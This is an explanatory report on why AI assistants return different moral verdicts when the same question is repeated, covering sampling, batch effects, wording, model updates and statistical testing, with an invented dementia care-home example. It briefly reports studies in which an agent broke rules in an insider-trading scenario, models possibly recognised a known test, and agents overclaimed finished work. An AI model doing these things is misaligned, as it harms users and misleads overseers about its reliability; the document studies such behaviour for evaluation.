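# Weighing moral advice from an AI system that changes its verdict when asked again

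## Moral advice that changes when the question is repeated

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece after training on a very large body of writing. People ask these assistants moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or lend a brother money again. The answer often contains a verdict, a bottom-line moral judgement such as "permissible" or "wrong". If the same person asks the same question in a new conversation, the verdict may be the opposite. Someone who asks only once won't discover this and may well act on the answer. In a 2023 experiment with ChatGPT and the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save five), inconsistent advice shifted readers' own judgements.

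In an invented case used as the example throughout, a man's mother has early dementia and wants to stay in her own home. He thinks she would be safer in a care home, and he asks an assistant whether it would be wrong to move her. He then pastes the same text into nine more conversations. Across the ten conversations, the assistant answers "permissible" six times and "wrong" four times.

Each of those ten answers is a run, which in this report means one answer to a question asked in a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. A verdict share is the fraction of runs that give a particular verdict, so "permissible" has a share of 0.6 and "wrong" a share of 0.4. The modal verdict is the one that comes up most often over many runs. Here it is "permissible", though ten runs is a small sample.

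### How identical text produces different answers

A model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the process in *The Token Not Taken*. The model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text.

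The formula, known as softmax, gives token i the probability

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the decoder's choices spread beyond the top-scoring token. At a temperature of 1 the decoder samples from the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower values push probability towards the leading token, and higher values spread it out.

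To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model's answer to the son is a single token, and that at temperature 1 the model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.6 and "wrong" 0.4. The decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "permissible" if the number is below 0.6 and "wrong" otherwise. Only this number changes between runs; the question and the model stay the same. With the same two scores, the probability of "permissible" is about 0.98 at temperature 0.1, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.55 at 2.

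Lowering the temperature does not change the model's scores. At a temperature of 0.1, the son would see "permissible" nearly every time and might mistake that consistency for a firm verdict, even though its lead in the scores is as small as before.

This kind of sampling is repeatable in principle. A pseudo-random generator is an ordinary algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, and Hydari and Iqbal show that the same seed, model, text, software and arithmetic must produce the same output, token for token. Chat applications rarely let users set a seed. Some providers let developers set one, but may promise only best-effort repeatability because the systems behind the service can change.

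In real answers, the verdict seldom depends on a single token at the end. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so an early difference can change a verdict two hundred words later. Two runs of the son's question might both open with "What matters most here is her", and then one draws "safety" and the other "wishes". A paragraph about falls and unattended stoves then makes "permissible" a likely verdict in the first run, while a paragraph about her right to decide where she lives makes "wrong" more likely in the second.

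Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Their answers can still vary by chance, since the reasoning is itself a sequence of sampled tokens, and Hydari and Iqbal suggest that differences between such traces may be no more than the result of sampling over a longer chain. But the reasoning can hide where two answers diverged. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers who move between versions of its Claude models, Claude Opus 5 reasons in this way by default and returns the reasoning as an empty field unless the developer requests a summary. The son could compare his ten answers line by line and still not find where they diverged.

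### Temperature zero

On a shared server, identical text often gets different answers even at a temperature of zero. At that setting, the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling, a procedure called greedy decoding, so the answer should be the same every time.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Computing the scores for one token takes an enormous number of additions.

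Servers also process many people's requests together in batches to save time. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making model output repeatable, explains that the same request can share a batch with different requests on different runs, and that graphics processors divide up their sums according to the size of the batch. A different batch can therefore change the order of addition and slightly alter the scores. Usually this has no visible effect. But when the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out, and the text differs from that point on.

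The son's answer can depend, very slightly, on how many other people are using the service at that moment. According to Thinking Machines, the calculation comes out the same to the last bit when the batch of requests is exactly the same, but the batch changes with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines rejects, for this kind of computation, the common explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

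To measure how much responses vary, Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The team then replaced the routines whose results depend on batch size with ones whose results do not, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. This change makes the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

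The experiment counted differences in wording, so its eighty distinct texts need not disagree (Queens is in New York City), and it gives no estimate of how often a moral verdict would flip. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to when a verdict might flip. It tracked token probabilities across repeated computations and found sizeable fluctuation for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and far less for tokens near 0 or 1. The pattern held across four open models small enough to run on a single processor, but whether the fluctuation is as large in the largest commercial systems is an open question.

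In the care-home case, the final token's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 fall in the sensitive range. Even so, under greedy decoding, the fluctuation would have to close the whole gap to change the verdict at that point. The change seems more likely to start earlier, at one of the many places in a long answer where two continuations are nearly tied. Fu and colleagues also expect longer responses to be more vulnerable to these fluctuations.

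The question is becoming less relevant to many users and developers because providers have withdrawn the temperature setting. Anthropic rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or later Opus models, and says that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quotes an error message from a small GPT-5 model that accepts only the default value of 1. This is a user's report, not an OpenAI policy statement, but it suggests a similar restriction. A deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system in front of users and sets its instructions, can get exact repetition by running an open model on its own servers with the right routines, but should plan for variation with a hosted commercial model.

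### When the source itself has changed

Even when a user repeats a question word for word, the model often receives different input, unlike in the cases discussed so far. The application places the question in a longer document, which Hydari and Iqbal say may also include the deployer's instructions, earlier conversation, stored memory, retrieved documents and the results of tools. If any of these differ, the model receives a different request.

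Users usually cannot see the instructions that deployers write. A company that sells home-care services might instruct its assistant to support older people's independence, while a hospital discharge team might tell the same model to put safety first. The son could paste his question into both and get opposite verdicts, each quite stable. Stored memory can also affect the answer by adding information about the user. If the son mentioned last month that he has not slept properly since his mother began wandering at night, and the application kept a note of it, the model may receive that morally relevant fact with his question even though he did not type it today. Such an answer does not count as a run in the sense above, so repeating a question fairly requires switching memory off first.

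A verdict can also change because the provider has replaced the model. Given the same text, the new model scores the possible next words differently at every step. Anthropic tells developers to expect changes in manner as well as ability, and describes Claude Opus 4.7 as more direct and opinionated than Opus 4.6. None of the changes it lists is specifically about moral verdicts, but a model that hedges less could plausibly answer "permissible" where the older one answered "probably fine, but", even if both weigh the considerations the same way.

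### Four kinds of change

The son's ten answers show run-to-run variation, which means the verdicts differ between runs of the same text. This variation comes mostly from sampling and partly from the numerical effects of batching.

Wording variation is the difference in verdicts between texts that state the same morally relevant facts. A user might write "put her in a home" where he first wrote "move her to a care home", or mention her safety before her wishes. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, then asked again with the two in reverse order. In 26 of 30 sets of comparisons, the reversal changed the resulting ranking or the way the choices failed to form one. Random sampling cannot explain the difference, because they measured the probabilities of the first token of each answer. This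 method also limits the result, because the models had no chance to reason before answering.

An assistant can change its verdict within a single conversation after the user objects. For example, it answers "permissible", the son replies that this feels like a betrayal, and it then answers "wrong". The new verdict may be justified if the son also mentioned that he had promised his mother she would never have to leave, because the promise is relevant to the question. The change is a fault if he only showed that he disliked the answer.

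The last kind of change is between model versions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) treats a changed model as a different procedure, and the same rule suits moral advice. Six runs from before an update and four from after it should therefore be counted separately, not pooled as ten.

### What a mistaken moral verdict is

A moral verdict is mistaken if it calls an act wrong that is not wrong, or permissible when it is wrong. Using "mistaken" in this plain sense doesn't require a theory of what moral truth consists in, but nobody has an answer key to check moral verdicts against. Liu can score repeated answers because his test questions have known answers, and he warns that agreement between runs may only mean that the system reliably makes the same error. Even ten answers of "permissible" would therefore not have shown that the move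 was permissible.

The two verdicts contradict each other, because an act is permissible exactly when it is not wrong. If the son's question has one correct answer, then either four or six of his ten runs were mistaken.

Some mistakes in an answer are easier to catch than a wrong verdict. An answer may rest on the assumption that a person with early dementia can no longer make decisions about her own life, which is often false, or its reasons may not support its conclusion. The verdict can still be right by luck.

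A moral relativist holds that acts are right or wrong only relative to a standard, such as that of a culture or a person. On this view, "permissible" and "wrong" can both be true if one run applied a standard that puts a parent's safety first and another applied one that puts her wishes first. But the son asked relative to some standard, presumably his own or his family's, and the two verdicts still conflict relative to that one. He would also need to know which standard each run used, and he can't learn that from the verdict alone.

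Someone may instead think that the case has no single answer. They might mean that both choices are acceptable, so that the son may either move her or keep her at home. In that case "permissible" is correct and "wrong" is mistaken. Or they might mean that it is indeterminate whether the move is wrong, perhaps because there is no common measure for weighing safety against self-determination. Then both verdicts are too strong, and the accurate answer is that the question is not settled either way. A 6 to 4 split is not by itself evidence of indeterminacy, since sampling could produce the same split on a question with a definite answer.

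### Further terms

- Flip rate: the fraction of cases in which a stated change to the prompt (the text sent to the model) changes the verdict.
- Majority vote: taking the verdict that most runs give as the combined answer.
- Credence: a person's degree of confidence in a claim, between 0 and 1. A verdict share describes the assistant's output and is not a credence.
- Moral uncertainty: doubt about which moral view is right, as distinct from doubt about the facts, such as how likely the mother is to fall at home.
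- Choiceworthiness: how strongly a moral view favours or opposes an option, expressed as a number where the view allows it.
- Moral deference: adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without seeing for oneself why it is true.
- Withholding: giving no verdict, whether or not the system still offers facts, reasons or a referral.

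## Measuring how much the verdicts vary

If the son asked his question another ten times, he could easily get eight "permissible" and two "wrong", or five of each, even if nothing about the assistant had changed. To interpret his 6 to 4 split, he needs to compare runs that differ in one respect at a time and know roughly how much the count could vary by chance.

### Collecting and coding the answers

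The son first saves his full question so that every run gets exactly the same text. Before he reads any answers, he decides which verdicts to count. Some answers may end with something like "only your family can decide this", so he adds "no clear verdict" to "permissible" and "wrong". He also needs a rule for conditional answers. If an answer calls the move permissible provided he has tried carers at home, he might count it as "permissible" if his question says he has tried them, and as "no clear verdict" if it doesn't.

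He then switches memory off, opens a new conversation for each run, and notes the date, the model and any settings. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation doesn't count as another run, because the first answer is now part of the input. Developers should likewise send a separate request for each answer, because answers generated together in one request may resemble each other more. Van Buuren (2026) used separate requests for factual questions in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*.

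Small changes in context can affect a chatbot's answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put 55 policy questions to five chatbot configurations through their ordinary chat interfaces, twice a day for 30 days. Answers differed more between days than within the same day, most likely because the order of the questions changed daily. One provider, Mistral, also changed its system in the middle of the month.

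After sending the same text repeatedly, the son can reword it. Messing (2026) requires that different wordings keep the task, the content, the answer format and the level of reasoning the same (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). By this standard, he can replace "move her to a care home" with "put her in a home", but he can't add "after her second fall", because the fall is a new fact.

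If the question lists the options, half the runs should list them in reverse. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models 20 moral dilemmas and found that some models favoured the option listed first and others the one listed last. Half the runs should also reverse the direction of the question. Huang sometimes asked "do you approve?" and sometimes "do you oppose?". With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the option with the better overall consequences 91 points less often when endorsing it took a "yes" than when it took a "no". The exact figure is uncertain because some of that model's answers could not be parsed, but anyone who had used only one form of the question would have badly misread the model. Averaging over both forms cancels much of this effect.

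It also helps to let the assistant answer in its own words and classify the verdict afterwards. Huang used two models from different families to do the classifying, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. They never assigned opposite verdicts. All 159 disagreements were about whether an answer gave a verdict at all, so a person should check the answers where that is unclear.

A model used to classify the assistant's answers also varies. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted leaving work unfinished, and repeated each of 774 judgements eight times on identical text. All eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single judgement matched the majority 97.7% of the time. If a model misclassified 2.3% of answers at random, an assistant that never changed its verdict would seem to contradict itself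 in about 4.5% of pairs of runs.

### What ten runs can show

The son's verdict share of 0.6 for "permissible" is an estimate of the underlying share, which is the share he would get if he asked the question a very large number of times.

If the underlying share is p, the chance that two new runs disagree is 2p(1 − p). When p is 0.6, this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two verdicts. If the son's sister pasted the same text into the same assistant, she would have a nearly even chance of getting the opposite verdict from his.

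Another common measure is normalised entropy, which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses for repeated verdicts. For K permitted verdicts with shares p₁ to p_K, it is

−Σ p(i) log p(i) / log K

Normalized entropy is 0 when every run gives the same verdict and 1 when the runs divide evenly among all the permitted verdicts. With two permitted verdicts, a 6 to 4 split gives 0.97 and a 9 to 1 split gives 0.47.

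With only two verdicts, the share of the modal verdict, the chance of disagreement and the entropy all carry the same information, so the son can use whichever he finds easiest. With three, they are no longer equivalent. Splits of 6–4–0 and 6–2–2 have the same modal share, but their normalised entropies are 0.61 and 0.86. Normalised entropy also depends on K, the number of permitted verdicts. The son's ten answers, split 6–4, score 0.97 if he permits two verdicts and 0.61 if he permits a third that never occurs. Anyone who reports a normalised entropy should therefore also state K.

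The son also needs a 95% confidence interval, because these figures don't show how much the small number of runs limits the result. In the standard exact method, the lower end is the lowest underlying share of "permissible" answers that would still produce six or more in ten runs at least 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the highest share that would still produce six or fewer that often. For 6 out of 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so he can't conclude that "permissible" is the assistant's usual verdict. Sixty out of 100 would narrow it to about 50% to 70%.

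Unanimous runs can mislead more easily. Suppose all ten answers had been "permissible". If the system answers "wrong" a fraction q of the time, ten runs would all give the other verdict with probability (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% only when q reaches about 0.26. So after ten identical answers, the system could still give the other verdict up to about 26% of the time, at a one-sided 95% limit. That limit is 45% for five identical answers, 10% for thirty and 3% for a hundred.

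Five runs are still worth a user's time, because they usually expose a large split. They will show both verdicts 91% of the time if the underlying split is 60 to 40, but only 41% of the time if it is 90 to 10.

### Five wordings of the same question

The son now writes four more versions of his question, all with the same facts, and runs each ten times. He uses his first ten runs as the results for the original version.

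| Wording | "Permissible" out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1. Original text | 6 |
| 2. Her safety mentioned before her wishes | 7 |
| 3. "Put her in a home" instead of "move her to a care home" | 2 |
| 4. "Would it be permissible" instead of "would it be wrong" | 6 |
| 5. The same facts as a short list | 9 |

The five shares average 0.6, as before. They would differ somewhat even if wording had no effect, because each comes from only ten runs. To separate the effect of wording from sampling variation, he compares the observed variance with the variance that sampling alone would produce.

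The shares differ from the average by 0, 0.1, −0.4, 0 and 0.3. Their squares add up to 0.26, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of wordings) gives an observed variance of 0.065. If every wording had an underlying share of 0.6, the expected variance would be 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. The difference, 0.041, is the estimated variance due to wording. Its square root is 0.20, so a change of wording typically moves the underlying share by about 20 percentage points (one standard deviation).

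Chance alone would produce a spread this wide roughly three times in a hundred. But the estimated wording effect depends heavily on wording 3. Without it, the observed variance is 0.020, slightly below the 0.021 that sampling would produce, so the estimate drops to zero. The son's next twenty runs would be most useful for repeating wording 3 to see whether its share stays low.

Pooling all 50 runs would hide this. If the son treats them as 50 independent runs of one question, the standard error of the average share (its typical sampling error) is 7 points. If he wants to know how the assistant answers across all the ways he might phrase his question, the five wordings are a small sample of those phrasings, and the standard error rises to 11 points. Messing found a bigger gap in two applications, safety ratings and political ideology, where the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller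 than the corrected ones.

A flip rate can mislead in a similar way if it compares single runs. At an underlying share of 0.6, two runs of the original text disagree 48% of the time. A run of the original and a run of wording 3, which has a share of 0.2, disagree 56% of the time. The disagreement rate rises by only 8 points even though the share falls by 40. Comparing modal verdicts over many runs is better. By that standard, one of the four rewordings flips the verdict, so the flip rate is 25%.

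### Dividing a limited number of runs

With a fixed number of runs, a user has to choose between more wordings and more repeats of each. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, worked out a split for questions with two possible answers. He drew m prompts at random from some population of prompts and ran each n times, for a total budget of B = mn runs. The quantity he wanted to estimate was the share of the less common answer to each prompt, averaged over the population. He proved that the expected squared error is at most

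1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

The first term comes from sampling only some of the prompts. The second comes from a bias that makes a model look steadier than it is when each prompt is repeated only a few times. If a prompt's true split is 50–50, two runs will agree half the time, which looks like no variation, so the estimated share of the less common answer averages 25% instead of 50%. With ten runs, it still averages only about 38%. The third term is ordinary sampling error.

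For a fixed budget of B runs, the bound is smallest with m = √(πB/8) prompts and n = √(8B/π) repeats of each. Fifty runs give about 4.4 prompts with 11.3 repeats each, close to the son's five wordings with ten repeats. Ten runs give about two prompts with five repeats each, which is a reasonable plan for a user but will reveal only drastic differences between the two wordings. If wording made no difference and six of the ten answers were "permissible", a particular wording would still get five of those six about 2% of the time, and one or the other would get five about 5% of the time.

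Nowak's result has limited use here. The bound is loose, since for five prompts and ten repeats it allows a typical error of 26 points on a quantity that can't exceed 50. Nowak's prompts are also drawn at random from a population of tasks, while the son picked his wordings by hand. Most importantly, Nowak's measure doesn't detect disagreement between wordings. If three wordings always produced "permissible" and two always produced "wrong", the less common answer to each wording would have a share of zero, and the assistant would look perfectly consistent.

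Using more wordings and fewer repeats gives a more precise estimate of the average share over all wordings. With the variances from the son's table, the standard error for 50 runs is about 11 points with five wordings, 9 with ten and 7 with fifty. But the table was meant to separate wording effects from chance, and the son could not do that with only one run per wording. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of dividing a budget between tasks and repeats. Their method uses disagreement between runs of the same task to bound the error. On a set of programming problems, it gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median width reduction of 31%.

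### Nine models in three scripted dilemmas

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a much larger version of the five-wording test. They tested nine models as AI agents, which act through software tools, in three scripted situations where the agent had to either take a particular action or decline to.

In the first case, an agent monitoring an industrial site finds a developing leak. It has instructions to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a spill. In the second, a technical-support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned one down because of her budget. In the third, a prospective customer asks a financial company's agent what happens to his data, and the agent has instructions to link to the privacy policy instead of answering directly.

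Each scenario had five full paraphrases and five levels of stakes. For example, the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Libert and colleagues ran each of the 25 combinations, or cells, 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They also ran 50 cells of clear-cut versions, in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option, 20 times each. The total was 10,500 runs per model.

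They calculated four measures, each with a maximum of 1:

- Stability, S, is high when paraphrases make little difference. At each level of stakes they take the variance between paraphrases and subtract the expected sampling variance, as in the son's table. They average the result over the levels, divide by 0.30 (the largest value possible with five paraphrases), take the square root and subtract it from 1. The son's table would give 1 − √(0.041/0.30) = 0.63.
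- Monotonicity, M, is high when rising stakes push the verdict share in one direction. It is the net change from the lowest stakes to the highest, divided by the total movement along the way, with a correction for chance. If the mother's falls became more frequent and the share of "permissible" went 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, the net change would be 0.6 and the total movement 0.8, which gives 0.75 before the correction.
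- Decisiveness, D, is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share at each level of stakes. It is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The son's 6 to 4 split gives 0.04.
- Pareto viability, P, is 2c − 1, where c is the fraction of clear-cut runs in which the agent took the option that everyone favoured. Choosing at random gives 0.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, the fourth root of their product, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. The last column of the table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between two paraphrases at the same level of stakes.

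| Model | Leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
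| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one paraphrase produced the action almost every time and another almost never, though the facts and stakes were the same. Eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 percentage points between paraphrases. These are worst cases, since each is the widest of a model's fifteen gaps (five levels in each of three scenarios), but sampling error with 100 runs per cell is far too small to explain them.

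The scores did not carry over from one scenario to another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data policy. A deployer who had tested it only on the leak would not have known that it would score so much lower on the data policy.

Monotonicity was usually high, with only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, a large but sensible change. Decisiveness was often low, and in the data-policy scenario six models scored below 0.20. Libert and colleagues pool the five paraphrases before calculating decisiveness, so a low score can reflect differences between wordings as well as variation between runs of the same prompt. If two wordings always led to opposite actions, the results would split evenly with no run-to-run variation. The scores therefore don't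 quite support their conclusion that the same prompt produced opposite actions about half the time.

Consistency could also come from rigidity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the data policy at every level of stakes, so it scored a perfect 1.0 for decisiveness. But it still disclosed the policy in clear-cut cases where the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. Its Pareto viability in those cases was 0.43.

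The experiment's main limitation here is that it tested scripted actions, not conversational advice. The agent had to make one yes-or-no choice under time pressure, and the experiment recorded whether it acted. An assistant advising the son can hedge, ask about his mother's doctor or set out both sides. Libert and colleagues expect a model that is unstable in a controlled setting to be unstable in looser ones too. That is plausible, but the 99-point gap doesn't measure how much the son could change the assistant's answer by rewording his question.

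### Other moral questions and newer models

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, studied questions closer to ordinary moral judgement. They asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, about patients whose own behaviour may have contributed to their illness. One question was whether a smoker is responsible for missing out on a kidney transplant. Each configuration answered on a five- or seven-point scale, in ten fresh sessions per condition at a temperature of 1.

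One measure of variation is the modal-response frequency, the share of sessions that gave the most common answer. The median across configurations ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. On the five-point scale, sessions agreed most on whether the patient was responsible for the behaviour (84%) and less on whether he was responsible for being denied treatment (68%).

Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance levels of 20% for five options and 14% for seven. This comparison makes the models look too consistent. In ten random picks from five options, the most common option gets about 38% on average, because some option usually gets more than an even share by chance. The medians are still well above 38%. On the other hand, the frequencies understate how often the models stayed on the same side, because a move from "yes" to "definitely yes" counts as a different answer.

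How much verdicts vary also depends on the dilemma. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ran four older models 100 times in each of 144 conditions. All 100 runs gave the same verdict in 52% of cases. This rose to 70% for choices between saving many people and saving few, and fell to 40% for choices between saving the young and saving the old.

Huang tested some models newer than those Libert and colleagues tested. He gave three of his models the same prompts again days or weeks later, with reasoning off. The answers matched 97.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna's average position barely moved between the two rounds, so its changes ran about equally in both directions, which suggests run-to-run variation rather than a drift in the model's views.

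The nearest evidence on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, is about grading research, not moral advice. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), each model graded research submissions four times. Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Opus 5.5 for 57.7%. Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent on the individual points that made up the grade, but its disagreements more often fell on the points that decided whether a submission passed. Moral advice could vary in the same way, with two answers discussing safety and autonomy in nearly identical paragraphs but reaching different verdicts.

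### Testing before release

A deployer can test far more than the son can, and needs to, because the results will affect many users. The test should use the complete system that users will get, with the same instructions, reasoning settings and, if the provider allows a choice, temperature. Libert and colleagues tested seven models on a published scenario in which an agent is tempted into insider trading. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5% of runs at temperature zero and in 53% at temperature 0.6.

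The same scenario shows why deployers should write their own test cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules in 27,000 runs with varied wording, but Libert and colleagues could not tell whether those models were firmly disposed against insider trading or had learned to recognise a well-known test. A company that runs an advice service for carers would do better to base its tests on questions its users ask, with identifying details removed.

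Messing recommends running a small pilot that tests every combination of the factors likely to vary in use, then calculating how much of the variance comes from each. For moral advice, twenty questions in five wordings with five runs each would take 500 runs. The deployer then adds wordings if most of the variance comes from wording, or coding models if most comes from the models that code the answers. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judging model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeats, cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

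The deployer should then report results for each question as well as the average, since an average of 0.9 could hide one question on which the assistant's verdicts split evenly. The deployer should also repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model, with enough runs to detect a change. A deployer needs about 80 runs before the update and 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of "permissible" verdicts on one question has moved from 0.6 to 0.8.

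## Finding out why the verdicts vary

Sampling explains how one question can get two answers, but not why the assistant gave each verdict a substantial chance. If the son asked whether it would be wrong to steal his mother's savings, the assistant would almost certainly answer "wrong" in all ten runs, even with the same sampling method. Something in his question about the care home, or in how he asked it, makes the verdict vary. Finding out what it is may tell him which fact to check or which phrase to drop.

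### Possible causes and how to test for them

Each test changes one thing in the text and runs the new version several times.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | State the fact, then state its opposite | Each version gets a fairly steady verdict, and the two verdicts differ |
| A near tie between considerations | Settle the disputed facts, then slightly strengthen one side | The split survives the added facts, and small changes shift it a little |
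| Irrelevant wording | Change the words and keep the facts | The verdict share moves |
| The narrator's point of view | Tell the same story in the third person | The verdict share moves |
| The answer format | Ask for reasons before the verdict, or remove a list of permitted answers | The verdict share moves |
| A pull towards the user's own view | Add that the user thinks the act is right, then that he thinks it is wrong | The share moves towards whichever view he states |

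When verdicts vary, it is hard to tell whether a fact is missing or the reasons are nearly balanced. Suppose the son adds that a doctor says his mother cannot safely live alone, and the assistant now answers "permissible" nearly every time. Perhaps it had been making different guesses about her safety. But a strong new reason would also have settled the verdict if the case had simply been close. So he should also test the opposite statement, and reread the original answers to see whether they differ on the facts or only on how much each fact matters.

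### The tests applied to the care home

The son runs each changed version of his question twenty times. These results are invented, like the rest of his case.

| Change to the original text | "Permissible" out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A doctor says she cannot safely live alone | 19 |
| A doctor says she can manage at home with a daily carer | 4 |
| "Put her in a home" instead of "move her to a care home" | 5 |
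| "Put her in a home", plus "we would do it only if she agreed" | 15 |
| Original wording, plus "we would do it only if she agreed" | 16 |
| The story of "a man" and "his mother" | 11 |
| A request for reasons first and the verdict last | 12 |
| "I feel sure this is right" | 13 |
| "I feel sure this is wrong" | 11 |

The doctor's opinion makes the largest difference. The share of "permissible" verdicts is 0.95 when the doctor thinks the mother is unsafe on her own and 0.20 when the doctor does not. If about half of the original runs had treated her as unsafe and the other half had not, the share would have been about 0.58, close to the 0.6 the son got. When he rereads his ten answers, he finds that most of the "permissible" ones describe living alone as dangerous and most of the "wrong" ones mention carers who could visit.

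So he should ask her doctor. He can't pick the version with the steadier verdict, because he doesn't yet know which statement is true. Until he does, the 6 to 4 split remains the assistant's response to what he knows. If the doctor says the risk is moderate and could go either way, and the verdicts still split, a near tie becomes the better explanation for the variation.

"Put her in a home" had the lowest share of "permissible" answers in the earlier test of five wordings. The lowest of five results is often low partly by luck, so the son judges this wording on the twenty new runs alone. If its underlying share were 0.6, twenty runs would give five or fewer "permissible" answers only about twice in a thousand tries. The effect looks real, but it nearly disappears once the son adds to both versions that the mother would have to agree. He had left that out before, and "put" seems to have suggested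 that the family would force her to go.

If the gap had remained despite that sentence, he would need a different explanation. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest that incidental words could activate parts of the model that deal with the words' usual subject matter, and that this activity could alter the verdict. They recorded which neurons were most active in one small model on 54 moral prompts, and found that the automatically generated descriptions of some of these neurons matched the setting of the dilemma. They offer the idea as a hypothesis because they kept only one answer per prompt and did not alter any neurons to see whether the verdict changed.

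The last four rows of the table show no clear effect, but there could still be a moderate one, since eleven out of twenty is compatible with an underlying share from about 32% to 77%. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. With nine changed versions and a 5% chance on each, the chance of at least one is roughly one in three. A user with little time would do well to start with missing facts, because he can learn something useful about his mother as well as about the assistant.

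### When a change of verdict is justified

The assistant was right to shift its verdict after the doctor's statement, because the statement bears on whether the move is wrong and supports a change in that direction. If the share had stayed at 0.6, the assistant would have failed to respond to an important fact.

Other changes are a problem because, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) explain in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, a person who reverses his verdict on the same act needs a reason, such as something new that he has learned or thought of. Variation between runs cannot meet this condition, because the assistant learns nothing from one run to the next unless it searches the web and finds different pages.

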